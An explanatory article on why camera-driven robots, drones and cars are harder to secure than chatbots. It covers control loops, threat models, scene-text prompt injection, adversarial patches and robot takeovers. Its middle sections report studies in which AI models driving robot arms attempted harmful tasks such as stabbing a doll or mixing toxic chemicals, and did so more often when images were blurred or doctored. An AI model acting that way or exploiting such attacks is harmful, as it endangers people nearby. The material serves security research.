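# Why robots, drones and vehicles that act on camera input are harder to secure than chatbots

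## How a machine turns camera images into movement

Embodied AI means an AI system whose outputs move a machine in the physical world. Such machines can include delivery drones, driverless cars and household robots. A robot arm that repeats one preprogrammed weld does not qualify, because it needs no AI. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in these machines, distinguishes embodied AI by a closed loop in which the machine senses its surroundings, a learned model works out what to do, the machine moves, and the movement changes what it senses next. In perception-driven control, the next movement depends on what the model infers from sensor data, chiefly camera images. This lets a machine cope with places nobody has mapped in advance, but it also means the machine responds to whatever is in front of the lens, including things that strangers put there.

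Amazon's Prime Air delivery drones sometimes have to end a flight early because of problems such as sudden high winds or a cell tower outage. According to Amazon, the drone then switches from forward flight to a slow vertical descent and scans the ground with cameras and radar for people, animals, vehicles, poles and bad terrain. If a parked car is in the intended spot, the drone looks for another one nearby, and its navigation system can make that decision without a human. On an ordinary delivery, Amazon says, the drone hovers about 13 feet up and checks that the area is clear before it releases the package. Employees follow the flights on a map-like display with no live video, so nobody on the ground sees the camera images.

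One pass through the control loop runs like this:

observation → estimated state → plan → action → new world state → new observation

For the drone, the observation is a camera frame. The estimated state is the software's interpretation of the garden below (a flat lawn, a car two metres to the left). The plan is to descend to the lawn, and the action is a command to the motors. The drone drops a metre, creating a new world state, and the camera records a closer view. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same loop, with extra terms for the user's task and the system's memory. The estimated state is a guess, and every later step depends on it. An error in one pass also alters the frame that starts the next.

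Engineers build this loop in three main ways, which differ in how much of the middle anyone can inspect.

### The modular stack

In a modular stack, separate programs each pass their results to the next. A detector, which is a vision model that finds objects, draws boxes around a car and a dog. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame to estimate the dog's speed and direction. A planner compares patches of ground and picks one to land on, and a controller turns the descent into motor commands.

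Drone landing software usually scores the ground for flatness, slope, roughness and clearance, then rejects any patch with people, vehicles or water on it, according to the summary of the field in *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning for Interpretable Safe UAV Landing* (2025). The method in *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) treats the safety of a site as a probability that builds up over successive observations, and also requires the site to fit the aircraft's landing footprint. One bad frame should therefore count for less, but a false impression that persists from frame to frame would presumably build up too.

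Because the programs log what they pass to one another, an engineer investigating a bad landing can check whether the detector missed the car or the planner gave it too little weight. But the log doesn't cover what happens inside each program. Modern detectors are neural networks, so the engineer can see that the detector drew no box around the car, but not why.

### A language model as planner

Detectors are more reliable at finding objects than at determining how to respond to them. A person, for example, needs a wider detour than a rock. *LLM-Land* (Cai, Wu and Zhou, 2025) tries to fill this gap with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text. The system uses two small models. The first, BLIP, turns each camera frame into a one-sentence caption. The second is a language model from the Llama or Qwen family, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It receives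 the caption and three passages from a stored rulebook of obstacle types and safe distances, then outputs just two values: whether the obstacle moves and the lowest altitude allowed. A conventional controller then computes the flight path within those limits.

Cai and colleagues tested this in a simulator, with a humanoid figure wandering near the landing spot. A landing counted as a success if the drone touched down within half a metre of the target and stayed at least a metre from the figure. Over 50 trials, the controller alone, with a depth sensor, succeeded 34% of the time. The full system succeeded 96% of the time, and 74% in a second experiment in a simulated town. With the language model but without the rulebook, success fell to 6%, which Cai and colleagues attributed to inconsistent and incoherent output that disrupted the controller. This result matters for security because, even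 without an attack, bad text in the control loop made the drone land successfully far less often than it did with no text.

A later design, described in *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026), gives the model more to decide. Image segmentation first narrows down the candidate sites. A multimodal model then sorts them into suitable and unsuitable, using context such as the time of day or a nearby football match, and gives its reasons in ordinary language. The paper presents those reasons as an aid to auditing. They make the judgement readable, but a plausible reason is weak evidence of what drove the choice.

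### Images in, movements out

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into movements, without the intermediate programs. *AerialVLA* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds one for drones on OpenVLA, an open robot model with 7 billion parameters. The software stacks a forward view and a downward view into one image of 224 by 224 pixels, and adds a rough direction ("to your left") and a description of the target. The model produces three whole numbers between 0 and 98. The first stands for forward movement of up to 5 metres, the second for a climb or descent of up to 5 metres, and the third for a turn of up to half a circle either way. The output "00 49 49" means no movement, because 0 is the start of the forward scale and 49 is the midpoint of the other two. The drone lands if the model adds the word LAND, or if all three movements are close to zero.

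This process never produces a list of objects or a score comparing the lawn with the driveway. The model keeps no memory of earlier frames. An ordinary flight controller still holds the aircraft level, but learned control can also command the motors directly. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a network that turned a quadrotor's state into motor commands in 7 microseconds and steadied the aircraft after it was thrown upside down.

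Xu and colleagues see the lack of a separate detector as an advantage. In the systems they compare theirs with, a detector decides when to stop, and its failure puts the drone at risk. In unfamiliar scenes on a simulated benchmark, they report nearly three times the success rate of the leading alternatives. But removing the detector also removes a place where someone could have put a security check. Liu and colleagues point out that when a VLA produces no written plan, the movement command may be the only place to enforce a rule. Some VLAs also commit to several movements based on a single observation. *UAV-Flow++* (2026) explains that OpenVLA predicts its movements as a sequence of tokens, whereas a model called π0 generates a "chunk" of continuous movements together.

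| Step in the loop | Modular stack | VLM planner | VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated state | Exposed: objects, positions, ground scores | Partly exposed: a caption or a judgement in words | Hidden inside the network |
| Plan | Exposed: chosen site and path | Exposed: text or limits, then a path | Usually hidden |
| Action | Exposed: motor or velocity commands | Exposed: motor or velocity commands | Exposed: movement values |

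### What is in service in 2026

Commercial machines rarely match one column of that table exactly. Amazon's drone seems closest to the modular stack. Amazon says its perception system uses machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft, and that a separate computer monitors the main flight control program and can transfer control to a backup.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a robotaxi system in which one component fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for fast reactions, while a vision-language model (VLM) trained with Google's Gemini handles rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning beside an open lane, the VLM contributes a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo trains the components together as one network, but the system also outputs explicit objects and road elements,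 and a separate onboard layer checks every trajectory.

The alternative is a pure end-to-end network, which turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo (2026) argues that people cannot fully follow how such a network decides. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that Waymo has an obvious interest in that argument, and names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers on the other side. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of European approval, describes a system with eight cameras and a neural network that learns from human driving, which the driver must supervise at all times. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) report that several other manufacturers plan similar supervised systems from 2026 onwards. An end-to-end driving network closely resembles a VLA, but a VLA in the strict sense also takes an instruction in words. Xu and colleagues report that VLAs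 in this strict sense have had most of their success with robot arms and ground rovers, and their own drone flew only in simulation.

### The same path in a chatbot

A message to a plain chatbot takes a shorter route. The user types it, software places it after the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation, and the model produces text for a person to read. The text affects the world only if that person acts on it, and people can ignore a silly answer.

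Before a chatbot that reads web pages answers, a program fetches the pages and puts their text in the same input as the user's request, so the model's input includes text written by strangers. If the chatbot can also send email or run code, its output takes effect without anyone reading it first. In both respects it is more like the drone than the plain chatbot, so a comparison between robots and chatbots depends a good deal on which kind of chatbot is meant.

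In direct prompt injection, an attacker enters instructions through the channel meant for the user's requests. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material, such as a web page or a sign within view of a camera, that the system will take in while doing something else.

### Words for attacks

Security researchers call the places where an attacker can act directly on a system its attack surface. At each of these places, less trusted information enters a part of the system that acts on it. The drone's attack surface includes its camera and radar, its radio link, its software updates and the delivery order. A threat model is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. For example, the attacker might be a neighbour who wants the parcel to land next door, knows nothing about the software and can place objects on the lawn. If the attacker is instead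 an engineer with a copy of the detector, the same drone may need quite different protection.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or constructed to make a model get it wrong. Often a person would hardly notice the manipulation or would think it harmless. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates digital adversarial examples, which change an image's pixel values, from physical ones, which change something real, such as a road sign or the light falling on it.

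Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurred, and it depends heavily on the stage at which a study measures it. Liu and colleagues define one rate for trials in which the plan meets the attacker's goal and another for trials in which the final state of the world does. In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants a drone to land on a driveway. The plan selects the driveway in 80 of 100 trials, but the controller blocks most of those descents because a car is in the way, and the drone lands there only 20 times. The success rate is 80% for planning and 20% for execution, and a headline could accurately report either figure.

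### Accidents and attacks

In engineering, safety concerns harm from accident or error, while security concerns harm that someone intends. The same missed obstacle can be a failure of either. Suppose a drone is landing on a driveway where a low trailer is parked under a wet tarpaulin. The tarpaulin reflects the sky, so the detector misses the trailer and the drone crashes into it. That is a safety failure. If a neighbour had instead covered the trailer with a pattern computed to make the detector miss it, the detector's output and the crash would be the same, but it would be a security failure. Feng and colleagues give a case with lidar, where a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure.

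Showing that a machine rarely has accidents takes different evidence from showing that it resists attacks. Makers can estimate an accident rate by flying or driving a great deal. Tesla's dossier cites 6.5 billion miles of customer driving, along with more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities without a safety-critical event. These are the company's own safety figures, and presumably almost nobody along those miles was trying to fool the cameras. An attacker picks the place, the hour and the object, so the failure rate on ordinary streets sets no upper limit on how often someone could cause a failure on purpose.

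## The argument that embodied systems are harder to secure

"Harder to secure" can mean at least three things. Robots might be easier to attack than chatbots, so that an attacker needs less skill or access for the same chance of success. They might be harder to defend, so that a maker has to spend more money, or give up more of what the machine can do, to reduce that chance. Or a successful attack might do more damage. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be true without the others.

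A rough product keeps them apart:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

A company's losses from attacks depend on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. If 10,000 people try to trick a shop's chatbot into an undeserved refund, and 5% of them succeed and get $20 each, the shop loses $10,000. If ten people try to crash a company's delivery drones, and half of them succeed and destroy $2,000 of equipment each, that company also loses $10,000, although its drones were ten times as easy to fool and each success cost a hundred times as much. The research literature is a poor guide to the real values. Liu and colleagues catalogued 58 attacks, most of them on machines controlled by large models, but they warn that paper counts reflect researchers' attention and are little evidence of how often anyone attacks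 a machine in use.

### Five premises

The argument that robots are harder to secure rests on five premises:

1. Anyone near the machine can write to its input.
2. The machine cannot discard that input and still do its job.
3. The machine's output becomes movement, and the movement changes the next input.
4. Defences must act within a deadline, and refusing or stopping is not always safe.
5. Nobody has a complete specification of correct seeing to verify the machine against.

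Anyone nearby can change a drone's camera input, as a neighbour does by parking a trailer on the driveway, but it is harder to change it in a way that benefits an attacker. Liu and colleagues point out that an attack through the environment has to work at whatever angle, distance and lighting the machine happens to have, even if something partly blocks the view, whereas text typed into a chatbot arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it. Someone attacking through the environment also has to be on the spot, or get an object there, which limits how many machines one person can reach. People can overcome these obstacles. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes text attacks that worked on a small robotic car in varying light.

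A drone that ignores its camera can't tell whether a dog is on the lawn, and no map will show the dog. The second premise holds for facts like this one, which the task requires and only the camera supplies. It fails for facts available from elsewhere, such as altitude. The premise applies to false information as well as hidden instructions. A developer can at least try to make a chatbot treat a web page purely as information, with no power to give orders. Doing the same with camera input would not be enough to protect a drone, because false information alone can change what it does. If the drone's software infers that a person is standing below, the drone should move away without being ordered to.

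The third premise is true of every robot, but feedback usually helps the defender. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the next frame shows the drift and the controller corrects it. Let e be the drone's distance from where it should be, k the fraction of that error still there after one pass through the loop, and d the new error that an attacker adds on each pass:

next e = k × e + d

If the drone starts with zero error, the loop halves the existing error on each pass (k = 0.5) and the attack adds 0.2 metres each time, the drone settles 0.4 metres off target. If each pass instead makes the existing error 10% larger (k = 1.1), the drone is about 3.2 metres off after ten passes and still drifting. Liu and colleagues are describing this growing case when they warn that a small error can amplify over a long task. The attack can also succeed when the loop works perfectly. If a false image has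 shifted the software's estimate of where the lawn is, the controller will fly the drone accurately to the wrong place and measure no error.

Delays from safety checks matter most for fast machines. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during a one-second check. A chatbot's developer can hold an answer back for a few seconds while a second model reads it, and the user will hardly mind. Refusing is also nearly always safe for a chatbot, and stopping is often safe for a robot arm above a table. But a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a collision, and an Amazon drone that abandons its flight still has to find somewhere to land with help from the same cameras. Sometimes the attacker wants the machine to stop. Liu and colleagues list freezing and denial of service among the possible results of an attack.

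Many robots don't need to act quickly, though. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works evaluating robot capabilities in 2026* reports that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and notes that a household robot can be slow without losing its value if it works while the owner is out. A slow robot in an empty kitchen could wait for an elaborate check. The fourth premise therefore depends on how fast the machine moves and what is around it.

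As for the fifth premise, an engineer can specify that a drone must stay at least a metre from any person, and can prove things about a controller that receives the person's position. Specifying what counts as seeing a person is much harder, because the rule would have to give the right answer for every possible grid of pixels, including images of a person at dusk, a person behind a hedge and a life-size poster of a person. "Report a person exactly when one is there" is a good rule, but the software can't check it, because the rule refers to the drone's actual surroundings and the software has only sensor readings. The premise also requires that partial rules aren't good enough, though some are useful, such as a rule that a parked car can't vanish between two frames.

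Even if the fifth premise is true, it gives little support to the claim that robots are harder to secure than chatbots, because nobody has fully specified what makes a chatbot's answer truthful or harmless either. Safe behavior may even be easier to specify for a robot, since its engineers can at least define a safe distance.

### Chatbots that browse and use tools

The claim that robots are easier to attack depends mostly on the first two premises, which also apply to a chatbot that can read web pages and use tools. Strangers anywhere in the world can write to its input, and it can't discard a page the user has asked it to summarize. An attacker can also reach far more chatbots than drones from one desk, so by that measure the chatbot may be the easier target.

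Part of the feedback premise also applies to software agents. An agent that edits a file, runs a program and reads the result has changed its own next input. It can also take irreversible actions, such as sending a confidential document to a stranger. But its developer has some options that a robot's maker lacks, namely running the agent in a copy of the system, holding its outgoing messages for approval and restoring deleted files from a backup. A robot's maker can test the robot in a simulator, but Liu and colleagues note that physical mistakes such as collisions, dropped objects and unsafe contact may be irreversible.

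The difference in how hard embodied systems and chatbots are to secure is one of degree. A car in traffic is much harder to secure than a chatbot that only writes text for a person to read. But it isn't obvious whether a slow robot arm in a locked warehouse is harder to secure than an agent with access to a company's payments, and the agent could probably do more damage.

### Narrow tasks, known physics and second sensors

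Robots also have some security advantages over chatbots, partly because many of them do only one job. A drone that only has to judge patches of ground doesn't need to read, so its designer can leave that ability out, and the drone then can't follow an instruction written on the lawn. Epoch AI says that most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings, and that nobody should assume their skills transfer unless a test shows it. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. It followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it. Restrictions like these make a robot less impressive, but they also give an attacker fewer ways to interfere with it.

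Physical limits also help protect embodied systems, because software can reject a detection that would require a car to jump ten metres sideways. Text has no comparable limits. A second sensor can also check the first. A flat picture of a car may fool a camera, but it presumably won't return the radar echo of a car. Amazon's drones and Waymo's cars both combine cameras with other sensors. A chatbot can look up a second web page, but the same attacker may have written that one too.

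For a narrow machine with several sensors, this is a good reply to the claim that robots are harder to defend. It works less well where the sensors measure different things. Radar can confirm that something solid is in the way, but it can't show whether a bottle contains water or bleach. Many designers are also giving up that narrowness. Liu and colleagues describe a shift from robots with predefined tasks and fixed interfaces to robots that take free-form language and may also read text in the scene, retrieved web pages, their own stored memories and messages from other machines. Such a robot combines the open-ended input of a chatbot with tools and the moving parts of a machine.

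If a general-purpose model controls the robot, however, one might expect it to bring along its training in refusing dangerous requests.

### Whether a chatbot's refusals carry over to a robot arm

Robocurve, a young American company that evaluates robots, ran two studies in 2026 that are relevant to this argument. The company has a stake in the subject. It says on its profile at Y Combinator, the start-up investor, that whoever builds the trusted measure of robot capability will become the reference for everyone else.

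The first study, RoboHarm, came out in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Robocurve connected three models to a pair of robot arms. Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI are general models, which received camera images and issued arm positions as tool calls. MolmoAct2, from the research institute Ai2, is a VLA, so it outputs movements directly. The researchers gave each model five tasks that a safe robot should refuse: stabbing a baby doll, heating a can of compressed air, putting a screwdriver in a toaster, putting a power bank in water, and mixing two cleaning products that give off toxic gas. Each model got each task 20 times, for a total of 300 trials. The researchers asked for each task directly, without using any trick to get past the models' safeguards.

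| Model | Refused on safety grounds, of 100 | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

Fable refused all 20 requests to stab the doll. On the other four tasks, it refused none of 80 requests according to Tom's Hardware, or one according to the Czech news channel ČT24. For Astra on the doll task, ČT24 reports one refusal, while Tom's Hardware reports no safety refusals but describes 19 of the 20 trials as "non-refused". Both may be right if Astra declined once for a reason other than safety. By either count, the two general models went ahead with nearly every request, except when Fable was asked to stab the doll.

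The zero for MolmoAct2 is less informative. The model can't answer in words, so it has no way to refuse, and a failed trial might look the same whatever caused it. Tom's Hardware reports that the model had completed none of 100 trials on Robocurve's test of harmless desk tasks eight days earlier, so the zero probably reflects a lack of ability.

Fable refused only the doll task. *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (Origo, 2026) quotes Jay Chooi, Robocurve's chief executive, as telling CNET that physical and visual settings differ considerably from those for which developers optimised language models. That is consistent with Fable's failure to refuse the other four tasks, whose instructions sound harmless. Putting a can on a burner is ordinary cooking unless the can holds compressed air, which the model has to recognise from the image. But as Tom's Hardware points out, the doll instruction was the only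 one to name a violent act, and the doll was the only human-like target. RoboHarm can't separate these two explanations for the refusal. Digital Trends notes that it used only one wording per task. Fable's 80 trials without a refusal were four scenes repeated 20 times each, so they are good evidence of consistency in those scenes but weak evidence about others.

Whether an action is harmful can also depend on what happened earlier. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes a defence called PROTEA, which reviews each step of a robot's plan in light of the earlier ones. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has just put someone's medication in it. A model that checks only the latest request or camera frame would miss this.

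Some harmful tasks in RoboHarm went unfinished because of clumsiness. Fable completed the toaster task in 6 of 20 trials and Astra in 7, according to ČT24. The arm overheated in 25 of the 300 trials, but excluding them raises Astra's completion rate only from 61.9% to 64.5% of attempts. Clumsiness is unlikely to remain a protection. Anthropic reports that models are improving in its own robotics tests, though unevenly, and that scores depend on the robot body and the control interface as much as on the model.

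Earlier models had similar trouble. In a study that Lindahl (2025) describes, researchers gave language models everyday robot scenarios, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult, and built harmful requests into them. Euronews' *AI powered robots are unsafe for personal use scientists warn* (2025) reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and that all approved taking away a user's wheelchair, crutch or cane. OpenAI's model at the time even accepted a plainly threatening request, for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. Users can also jailbreak robots by persuading the model to drop a refusal. Alexander Robey, first author of a paper on the problem, says in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that the field must "move far beyond current alignment efforts".

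Robocurve's second study, RoboSpoof, appeared in November and changed what the models saw. Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) identifies the five models only by maker: two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, all on their highest reasoning setting. Each controlled two arms and watched through three low-resolution cameras. The five tasks overlapped with RoboHarm's and included the doll, a toaster and hazardous chemicals. Every model did every task 12 times under each of three conditions, for 900 trials. The researchers left the images clear in one condition, blurred them in another to imitate an unclear lens, and used AI to disguise the hazard in the third. In the disguised images, the doll became an apple, the toaster became a pot, and the chemicals had the labels of ordinary drinks.

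ASCII.jp (2026) reports that the models attempted the task in 81 of 300 trials with clear images, 263 with blurred images and 291 with altered ones.

The last figure is the highest, but it is the least informative about refusal. A model that sees an apple in an altered image has no reason to refuse an instruction to stab it. The altered images do help with the puzzle that RoboHarm left open, though. In a post that ASCII.jp reproduces, Robocurve says the attempt rate on the doll task reached 100% with tampered video. If the word "stab" had been enough to trigger a refusal, disguising the doll would have made no difference, so what the models saw must have mattered too, at least in this group of models.

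Blurring removed evidence of danger without adding a false object. A careful person with a knife, told to stab an indistinct shape on a table, would ask what it was. The models mostly went ahead, and the number of trials without an attempt fell from 219 to 37. We would need the models' own descriptions of the blurred objects to know whether they mistook them for something harmless or were unsure and carried on anyway. Either way, the refusals depended on a clear view of the hazard. In a text chat, a user who wants dangerous help has to put the request into words, which the safeguard can examine. An instruction to a robot can be worded harmlessly even when an object in front of it makes the action dangerous, so the safeguard also depends on how clearly the camera image shows that object.

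The clear-image results of the two studies are hard to reconcile. Fable and Astra together attempted 177 of 200 tasks (88%) in RoboHarm, while the five models in RoboSpoof attempted 27%. The tasks, the models and perhaps the reasoning settings differed, and Arab 48 also refers to instructions that forbade harmful tasks, which may have helped. With such a large gap between two tests by the same company, neither percentage is a good estimate of how often a robot in someone's home would refuse. The gap also suggests that some refusals do carry over to robot arms, under conditions that nobody has yet identified. The published accounts don't describe a direct test, which would give the same model the same request and picture twice, once in a chat and once with an arm attached.

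In RoboSpoof, the researchers edited the video feed, left the objects on the table unchanged, and supplied the dangerous instruction themselves, so they did not test what a stranger in the room could do. To reproduce the altered-image condition, an attacker would need access to the camera's data, either inside the machine or in transit, and a way to give the robot orders. Blur is easier to produce, since a dirty lens might cause it without an attacker.

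## The scene as an untrusted input, and how altering it differs from hacking the software

An input channel is a route by which outside information reaches a machine, such as a drone's camera or a chat box. How far a maker should trust a channel depends on who can write to it, whether the machine can verify the source, and what the content may change.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What the machine can verify | What the content may change |
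|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box | The account holder | The account, though not who is typing | The task |
| Web page | The site's owner, its advertisers and anyone who can post a comment | The domain that sent the page, though not who wrote each part | The answer, but ideally not the task |
| Network message | Anyone with a valid key, or anyone connected if the network is unprotected | The sender's key, if the message carries a signature | Whatever the message format allows, such as a speed limit |
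| Street | Anyone present, and the weather | Nothing about the source | Speed, path and whether to stop |

Strangers can alter a street, just as they can post on a web page. A website can delete a comment and ban the account that posted it, and a network's owner can revoke a stolen key, but nobody can revoke a pedestrian's access to the pavement. Engineers can also limit what a network message can do. A message format that holds only a speed limit can't be used to order a car to change lanes. But limiting how much the street can influence a car's movements would make the car worse at avoiding people.

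### Why light carries no proof of origin

Computers usually use a digital signature to establish who sent a message. The sender combines the message with a secret number, called a private key, to produce a short code. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. This works because the receiver gets exactly the characters that the sender signed.

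Each pixel in a camera image measures how much light of roughly one colour arrived from one direction during the exposure, so a stop sign and a poster of a stop sign can produce the same value. The image also loses depth. An object's size in the image is proportional to its height divided by its distance, so a car 1.5 metres tall at 30 metres looks as big as a 5-centimetre-tall photograph of it at 1 metre (1.5 ÷ 30 = 0.05 ÷ 1). A second camera or a little movement will reveal that the photograph is flat, but neither will distinguish a full-sized dummy car from a real one.

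Some cameras can sign the pictures they take. The signature shows which camera took a picture and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show whether a stop sign in the picture was genuine. Printing a signature on the sign itself wouldn't help much, because anyone could photograph the sign and print a copy, including the signature.

Signed radio messages can supply some of the missing proof. A traffic light can broadcast its state, and a car can broadcast its position and speed. A receiving car can then reject messages from unregistered senders, and use time stamps to reject old messages that someone has recorded and sent again. But a registered car will sign a false position if its sensor is faulty or an attacker controls it. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that in a fleet of robots, the receiver of a claim has to establish which robot issued it, whether that robot has the authority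 to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. A car also still needs its camera to detect things that don't broadcast, such as a child or a fallen ladder.

A car can use a map to look up where the permanent signs and traffic lights should be. That helps it reject a stop sign that appeared overnight on a motorway, but roadworks crews also put up genuine signs overnight. The car also has to work out its own position to use the map.

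A registered marker is a printed pattern whose code the machine has on record, such as one on a landing pad. A drone that looks for one particular code won't mistake a doormat for the pad, but someone could still copy the marker or move it. If the drone also compares the marker's recorded position with a satellite fix accurate to 5 metres, it will reject a copy in the next street but accept the original after a neighbour has dragged the pad 3 metres onto the driveway.

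All these substitutes vouch for things that somebody registered in advance. Most of what a car or drone has to avoid hitting is unregistered.

### The first compromised trust boundary

If a drone lands in the wrong garden, the landing alone doesn't tell an investigator how the attacker got in. Liu and colleagues, whose survey comes from Wuhan University, classify an attack by the first trust boundary it compromises, meaning the earliest point at which the attacker acts directly on information that the system uses. They describe each attack in four parts:

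attack = ⟨entry, mechanism, propagation path, effect⟩

The entry is that first boundary, and the mechanism is the technical method. The propagation path lists the parts of the system that the false information passes through, and the effect is the final consequence. Suppose a neighbour puts up a board with text that makes a delivery drone controlled by a vision-language model land on his lawn. The entry is the text in the scene, and the mechanism is prompt injection. The path runs through the drone's plan and movement commands, and the effect is a parcel in the wrong garden. Stealing the operator's password and changing the delivery address would have the same effect, but the operator would then need to reset the password rather than change how the drone handles text.

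This rule stops analysts from classifying every attack by the last thing that went wrong. It also separates the attack technique from its entry point. Prompt injection can arrive on a sign, in a retrieved document or from another robot, and a defence at one entry point may do nothing at the others.

The survey lists twelve attack surfaces, or places where an attack can enter. The counts below come from its 58 attack records and 61 defence records, and add up to more than those totals because many records cover several surfaces.

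| Attack surface | What the attacker acts on directly | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, data and supply chain | Training data, model weights, third-party components | 16 | 12 |
| User instruction | The typed or spoken task | 15 | 8 |
| Context and memory | Stored history, retrieved documents, tool results | 2 | 2 |
| Physical semantic environment | Signs, screens and labels that the machine reads correctly | 10 | 5 |
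| Perception and sensors | Images, sound, laser ranging signals | 29 | 20 |
| World state and localization | The software's record of objects, positions and its own joints | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | Written reasoning steps, hidden representations | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning | Goals, subtasks, routes | 17 | 22 |
| Action interfaces | Code, tool calls, movement values | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware and networks | Messages between programs, credentials, cloud services | 6 | 2 |
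| Communication between robots | Claims and tasks that robots share | 4 | 4 |
| Execution control | Motor commands, stopping, availability | 5 | 18 |

This list can be divided more simply into software compromise and environmental manipulation. Software compromise changes the machine's code, model, messages or credentials, while environmental manipulation leaves all of those alone and changes what reaches the sensor. The three kinds of environmental manipulation change the signal, the appearance of something or its meaning.

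An attacker can change the signal by sending the sensor energy that the objects in view would not have produced, for instance by pointing a laser at a camera. An attacker can change the appearance of an object too, and could put an adversarial patch on a parked car so that the detector misses it. Changing the meaning involves something that the machine recognises correctly, such as readable text or an ordinary traffic cone. If a prankster leaves a cone in the road, a car that steers around it is working as its designers intended.

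Liu and colleagues classify both lasers and patches under perception and sensors because the raw observation is corrupt in both cases. That description fits the laser better, since a camera can photograph a patch accurately, and the two attacks need different repairs. A filter over the lens might block the laser, but the patch will keep working until somebody changes the model or adds another check. Neither repair would help with the cone or the text. For those, as the survey argues, the machine needs to track where the content came from and what that content is allowed to change.

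### What software attackers have reached

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it. They got in through the entertainment system and reached the transmission and the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States and sent owners corrected software on a USB stick. The phone carrier also blocked the route the researchers had used.

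A more recent case involves Unitree, a Chinese robot maker. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that in September 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. The flaw gave an attacker within Bluetooth range full control of the onboard computer in two four-legged models and two humanoids. The researchers said an infected robot could then find and infect others nearby without human help.

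Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, say the attack could use encryption keys shared by every unit. They also found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Even so, they called its security design the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes an older Unitree flaw that allowed remote surveillance without a login, and says the company has not applied security improvements consistently across generations of robots. In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed new ways to take over the G1, one of them also over Bluetooth. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree had already fixed a related fault in its cloud service that July.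 Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says that Laflamme praised the company's quick response, and that a software update on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, although he hadn't checked it himself.

Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was building an app to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller when he found that his credentials also worked for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and view maps of their owners' homes. DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January 2026, and it released automatic updates on 8 and 10 February. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that some concerns remained after the updates, including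 a way to view video without the security PIN. DJI apparently paid Azdoufal a $30,000 reward.

These people used wireless links, credentials and cloud services, and none of them had to fool a camera or a model. The Wuhan survey places such attacks under middleware and networks, a surface with only 6 attack records and 2 defence records. The counts are low partly because Liu and colleagues chose to leave out much conventional robot security and concentrate on machines controlled by large models. But a company that used the counts to plan its security budget would underspend on the entry points that these attacks used.

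### How the two kinds of attack compare

| | Software compromise | Environmental manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A network or wireless link, a credential, or a role in supplying the model or parts | A place within the sensor's view or range, or a way to get an object there |
| Traces left | Often logins, messages or altered files | The object, until someone removes it, and any sensor recordings |
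| Reach across a fleet | Potentially every machine with the same flaw, from one desk | Machines that pass the spot, although copies of the object may work elsewhere |
| Repair by update | Usually possible once the maker knows the flaw | Often partial, because other patterns or objects may still work |
| Who can fix it | The maker, or whoever runs the cloud service | The maker for the model, and the owner of the street or building for the object |

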